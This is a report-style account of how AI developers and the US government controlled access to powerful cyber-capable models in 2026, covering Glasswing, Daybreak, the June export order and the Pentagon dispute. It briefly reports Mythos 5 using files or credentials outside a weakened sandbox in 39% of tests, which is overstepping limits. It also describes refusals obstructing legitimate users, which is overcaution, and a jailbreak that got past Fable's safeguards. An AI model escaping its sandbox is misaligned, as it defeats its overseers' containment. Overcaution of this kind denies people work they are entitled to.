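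The US government gained influence over who could use Mythos after its June 2026 order forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Anthropic had to coordinate with the government before readmitting the other partners in the United States and abroad. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was still expanding access alongside "US government partners" in August.

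On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered vetted security teams less capable models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1 and future models. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access, for simulated attacks, is open only to organisations. The third tier, Specialized Access, has the fewest blocks and the strictest checks.

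This opened Mythos to companies far from meeting the original criterion. One member of the Defense Access tier, Interact Software, makes company intranets (*Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security*, 2026). Anthropic also offers Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws, which business customers can use without joining the programme. They get the results of this one defensive task, but Anthropic still restricts access to the model's other uses.

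### Daybreak

Glasswing first selected organisations by the damage an attack on them could cause. OpenAI instead judges applicants to Daybreak by the security work they have permission to do. It admits individuals and organisations, checks their identity, requires legal declarations about their work, limits what they may use the models for and monitors them. OpenAI did not disclose in its August 2026 announcement how many users it had admitted. Members of its separate partner scheme, such as the internet company Akamai, can build OpenAI's models into security products after OpenAI has reviewed their plans.

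Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for defensive work, but the models still refuse some requests because of their training. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work and to refuse less. OpenAI tested both tiers on requests for advanced techniques, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login:

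| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests. OpenAI can switch off a filter for a single account, but it had to train a second model to reduce the trained refusals. The test covers only the more dangerous kinds of work, so it provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of high refusal rates across the leading models.

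GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI rates "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. Daybreak customers received it first, on 3 September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At launch, Astra could review code for security flaws but would not create exploits. OpenAI planned to open more advanced work to trusted Daybreak users later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. By November there was also GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's comparison of security models.

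OpenAI's announcement gives no outside body a role in deciding who gets access, but the US government has tried to influence access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Economist wrote that the government was making up the rules as it went along to control access to Mythos and Sol.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Developers have also restricted access for companies that a competitor owned or was about to buy. In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a code editor, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to the company, with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, gave two reasons unrelated to safety. He said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and the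 editor regained access to Claude.

OpenAI cited Cursor's new owner when it decided to stop supplying the company with models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and two weeks later it gave notice that it would end access on 12 November and provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it and xAI had also violated OpenAI's terms. It added that it had a greater responsibility to make sure customers used its upcoming model, Astra, as agreed.

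The contract gave Cursor 76 days to prepare for the cutoff, far longer than Windsurf had when Anthropic cut it off the year before. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, a figure many users doubted. Cursor could still offer models from OpenAI's rivals, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

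OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI extended Cursor's access when 12 November came, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement has stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

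Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. It repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. A stricter contract is a sensible remedy if OpenAI worried that SpaceX would break the rules, but a company that only wanted better terms could have given the same notice and signed the same contract.

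### A precise instrument with two uses

The argument for access controls is that they can treat users differently. An export control on chips affects everyone who needs those chips, whether they study proteins or plan cyberattacks. A developer can block its model from writing an exploit for an anonymous user, allow it for a hospital's security team, and withdraw that permission the next day.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model for the same exploit, and one of them is a criminal. A classifier that sees only the request has to block all of them or none. Now suppose the developer vets them first, and that vetting admits 80% of the honest applicants and 2% of the criminals. The expected ratio of honest users to criminals is then

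(999 × 0.80) ÷ (1 × 0.02) ≈ 40,000 to 1,

compared with 999 to 1 before. The price is that the developer turns away about 200 honest applicants. These percentages are invented, but they show why a modest identity check can allow a developer to offer abilities that it could not safely offer to everyone.

Developers can restrict access only by characteristics they can check. Anthropic had to suspend both models for everyone in June 2026 because the order concerned foreign nationals and the company could not verify nationality in real time. Vetting users also does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest user. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, an improvement that came from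 changing the model.

Restricting access to a model also leaves out most defenders and may not hold back attackers for long. In June, when about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

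The main objection is that the developers choosing who gets access have a commercial interest in the choice. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all of which supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. They also maintain software and hardware that much of the world depends on, so a neutral judge might well have chosen them too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access could have given them an advantage over competitors who had to wait.

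When a developer loses money by refusing a customer, that is only weak evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic gives up sales by refusing Chinese-owned companies, but the same rule makes it harder for competing Chinese developers to learn from Claude. Comparing how a developer treats a competitor and an unrelated company that pose the same risk would provide better evidence. To make that comparison, outsiders would need to see the rejected applications and the reasons for rejecting them, which developers do not publish.

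Independent testers check other parts of the system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the testing organisations METR and Frontier Design examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable 5's classifiers and found them extraordinarily strong. Such tests can show whether a safeguard works, but not whether a developer refused a particular customer for safety reasons or to hurt a competitor.

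A regulator could require developers to justify refusing access and hear appeals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a part-public, part-private regulator for AI, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. However, The Economist expects the United States and China to restrict access to their models for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety, so a government-controlled regulator might not judge appeals on safety alone.

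## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

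### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model in development qualified. They could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help the government choose those partners.

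Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had shelved a nearly identical order in late May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

The signed order did not require developers to take part in the scheme, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing of new models. But that clause limits only the order, and the Commerce Department already had licensing powers under export law.

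Anthropic launched Fable a week later, before the scheme existed. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attacks on Fable's safeguards before the launch.

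### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable and Mythos, on Tuesday 9 June. They were one model with two sets of safeguards, as were the 5.2 versions that followed in November. Fable was open to the public, while only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos. That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify software flaws.

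*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised it during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, and said that the hacking abilities of other labs' models worried him too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

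This version comes from people familiar with Amazon. A source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). It is therefore unclear whether Amazon or the government approached the other first.

On Friday officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes, until 2:30, to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

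Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the laws he was using but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

The ban covered foreigners working in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Checking nationality was even harder because many requests do not come directly from a logged-in person. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that coding tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents might all be passing requests to Fable. An American company with even one Canadian contractor would have had to keep that person from using any of them. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

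Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the order's harm plain to customers, including businesses and governments in allied countries, which lost access without warning. But it is hard to see how Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality in one evening.

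### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a specific company needs a licence for a particular kind of export, even if the published rules do not require one. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about Chinese buyers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Public restrictions have often followed.

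The letters are quick to issue because they do not need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reports.

The order could reach people inside the United States because of a legal idea called a deemed export. If a chip designer in Texas gives controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this "release" as an export to India, since the colleague could take the knowledge home.

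Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in BIS's regulations, lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

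Lawyers doubted that either provision covers a person typing a question into Fable. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Its unenforced diffusion rule covered weights, and a user of Fable never sees the weights or the code. Three BIS opinions on cloud services, issued from 2009 to 2014 and still on the agency's website, also exempt remote use of software unless technology or source code is transferred.

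The government's best reply is that access can give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this to Claude. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, yet BIS's rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If such reconstruction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every answer a release.

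The order's breadth was also new. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, but the letter applied to a hospital in Canada and a French engineer at Anthropic. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using these grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Lutnick had a stronger case for employees who work directly with the weights, because that access probably is a release of technology. Mayer Brown also accepts that the reported abilities of these models give the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, nevertheless told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". He also saw a possible conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since courts have treated published computer code as speech.

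On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard.

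The legal doubts did not help Anthropic much. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, when the models had already been offline for 11 days. A week later the government withdrew the order, which left little for a court to suspend. A developer that considers such an order unlawful has to obey it while the case is pending or risk prosecution. Because competitors release new models every few weeks, the developer may lose more by waiting for a judgment than by meeting the government's terms.

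### How serious the finding was

Administration officials blamed the order on Anthropic's attitude as much as on the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

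The officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was urging emergency export controls before Fable came out.

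Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding was minor. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Fable had also written code to demonstrate a flaw in one case, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a law that required a transparent procedure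 and technical grounds.

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ordinarily ask an AI model and need answered. Her view carries more weight than Anthropic's own tests, although Anthropic chose her.

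Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI praised both the pre-order and repaired versions of Fable's safeguards. Outsiders cannot reconcile these accounts without seeing the government's assessment.

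The two sides were partly judging different risks. Anthropic concluded that an attacker could have got what Fable gave Amazon's researchers elsewhere. An official could reasonably worry more about the next jailbreak. Fable is Mythos with safeguards added, so only those safeguards keep the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous to release, and Amazon had got past some of them within three days. The administration used the same reasoning to explain why it left other labs' models alone. An official told Axios that those models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government.

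Anthropic answered that it had expected small breaches and had made Fable's classifiers deliberately overcautious for that reason. It added that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases. This is a convincing argument against demanding perfect safeguards, as officials reportedly did during the talks, but a less convincing one against pausing for a few days to repair a known flaw, since Anthropic repaired it during the shutdown. However, if the company's account is right, the government gave it 90 minutes and no details, which made such a pause hard to agree on.

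Amazon has said very little about its part. Its spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that the company does not share details of such discussions. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offered Fable on its cloud, so the shutdown hurt its business. It had also agreed to invest in OpenAI, which gained from Anthropic's absence. What Jassy wanted from his call to Bessent cannot be inferred from either fact. Telling the government was enough, without Amazon having to use its contract with Anthropic or cut off any chips.

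### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks broke off on Tuesday 16 June with the order still in force. The talks later resumed, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. This solved the first letter's practical problem, since Anthropic can check whether a customer is on a list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models.

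| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on the government's list |
| 1 July | The public again | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

The more dangerous version came back first, evidently because officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted the safeguards on a model open to everyone.

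Lutnick lifted the requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government also still had a say in which other Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to restore it.

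Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The price was more false alarms during ordinary programming. On the same day it published a longer set of commitments:

- It will give selected government agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and its own staff will help with the tests.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and hand over its reports on attackers before publishing them.
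- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a common voluntary standard for security and testing.

It's difficult to say how much of this was a concession. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Lutnick's three conditions, as Sobhan reports them, don't include computing power or joint research teams. Still, Anthropic made the offer while the government was holding back its most valuable product, and the offer goes well beyond the 30 days of access that Trump's order had invited developers to give.

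Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it could be turned into an attack and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have given Bessent and Amodei something more specific to argue about than whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously, though it would not have settled whether a small breach foreshadows a large one.

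The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets attributed the decision to lift the controls to industry criticism and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals. The government has not confirmed this. Critics suspected that it had singled out Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Sacks denied that. The treatment of OpenAI's next model suggests that the administration's concern went beyond one company.

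### GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI said it was releasing its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The company had shown the government what the models could do and told it who the partners were. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards a wider one, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". By August ordinary users also had access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

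OpenAI therefore went through a similar process without a licence requirement or a public fight. It had agreed to the government's request, whereas Anthropic, by the officials' account, had refused one. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. Kessler made a similar point in July, telling Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

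The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is only circumstantial. OpenAI gave it first to Daybreak customers, which resembles the trusted-partner stage in Trump's order. But OpenAI had its own reasons to start with customers it had vetted, because the model was rated "critical". The staged release alone does not show whether the government examined Astra for 30 days, helped to choose the first customers or asked for changes.

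The administration had finished the voluntary framework by then but had not made it public. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a way to test what advanced American models can do as hackers. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Without the text, a developer outside the talks could not know whether the framework would cover its next model.

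BIS could have written a public rule instead. Mayer Brown suggests that it could list the technical features that concern it in a temporary category for new technologies, so that every developer would know the threshold. In November BIS published a rule on rented chips, but that rule requires a licence for shipping the chips, which leaves open whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

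In early December, there was apparently still no binding rule on releasing models. NIST (CAISI's parent agency), the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued guidance in the autumn for incidents during training and testing, but it is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to put into practice a separate accord the companies had signed with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls and aims to have an independent board committee review whether it is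 keeping to the accord. None of these steps requires a company to wait for government approval before releasing a model.

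## The Pentagon's attempt to remove a developer's limits on use

A few months before the export order, the US government, as a customer, had tried to change Anthropic's terms. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on weapons that select and kill people without human control. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

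### From a contract to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin relied partly on statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not contest. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had no recorded security concerns about these terms, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

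In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions on use, and Anthropic gave up most of them. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, Dario Amodei defended the remaining two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

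On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. A dispute also arose that month over Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about this use, and that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with one of the department's software vendors. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive had doubted the operation's morality or only Claude's ability to do the job.

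Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's affiliates and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs. On 26 February Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

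Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. An official who feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude would be unlikely to want to force the company to keep supplying it, although a customer can see a supplier as both essential and risky, since losing one that is hard to replace does the most harm. Hegseth chose the designation, so neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act can make a developer supply a model without its usual terms.

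On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal notices arrived on 4 March and relied on two laws. The next day, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

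Little is public about what rival developers accepted. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break, and under Hegseth's January instruction that contract should contain the "any lawful use" clause. In a memo to his staff that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater", which suggests that it also provides for technical safeguards. However, he was describing a competitor's deal, and Lin's ruling does not set out its terms. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, in their personal capacities.

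### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in San Francisco and the other before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The second case ended in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two laws have similar definitions of a supply-chain risk, but differ in whose conduct they cover:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
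|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
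| Result | For Anthropic | For the department, by two votes to one |

Lin granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the key facts were undisputed. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly stated which uses it would not allow, and she wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting on contract terms.

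Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the department's own regulations require. He had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and explain why to Congress, but he only asserted that they were not. The regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

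His main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The developer of a closed model can usually do this, but Anthropic hands over a finished model that runs on systems the company cannot access. It cannot see the department's requests, and it cannot change or stop the model. The government gave up the point during the case and argued instead that Anthropic could hide a flaw in a later version. Lin answered that the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

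She then turned to the constitutional claims. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, so the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin found that it had not shown this. The department had accepted the two limits for two years, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance" in their posts. Michael wrote in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". One day after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

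The government had also denied Anthropic due process by imposing the measures before telling the company why or hearing its reply. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier in August about Hesai, which the department had labelled a Chinese military company. That court required notice and a chance to respond beforehand unless the government could show a particular need for speed.

As well as ruling against the formal designation, Lin ruled against most of the agencies that had carried out Trump's ban and against Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorised that order. Lin rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

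### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the words "any person" and "manipulate" in section 4713. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same list. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how Claude operates. Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic did so with "noble intentions", but held that its motives do not matter under this law.

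He also found the department's worry reasonable. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into a model before delivery remain in place even though the company cannot reach the model once it is deployed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cites Claude's refusals of government users and the argument over the overseas operation, which left the department unsure what it could count on. A critical defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage" when needed.

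Lin's ruling describes one such refusal from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody at Anthropic had meant to obstruct the agency, which supports the majority's view that trained restrictions can obstruct a government user without any hostile intent. However, the military uses a different version with fewer limits.

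The problem recurs with each update. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one, and the new model may refuse tasks that the old one performed. The department's tests will catch a new refusal only if they include a situation that triggers it. The department can keep using the version it has already tested, but it then falls behind as better models appear.

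This reasoning is weak because it applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Rao also called Claude a "black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, so by the majority's definition it manipulates them too. The difference was that Anthropic would not sign the clause.

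The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for that refusal to accept an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy. The wording of the two laws cannot explain this disagreement with Lin, because both courts were judging the motives behind largely the same events. However, Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, which went much further than a dispute over one department's contract would require.

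The two courts also differed on due process. The majority held that it was enough to notify Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that Hegseth had declared an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately.

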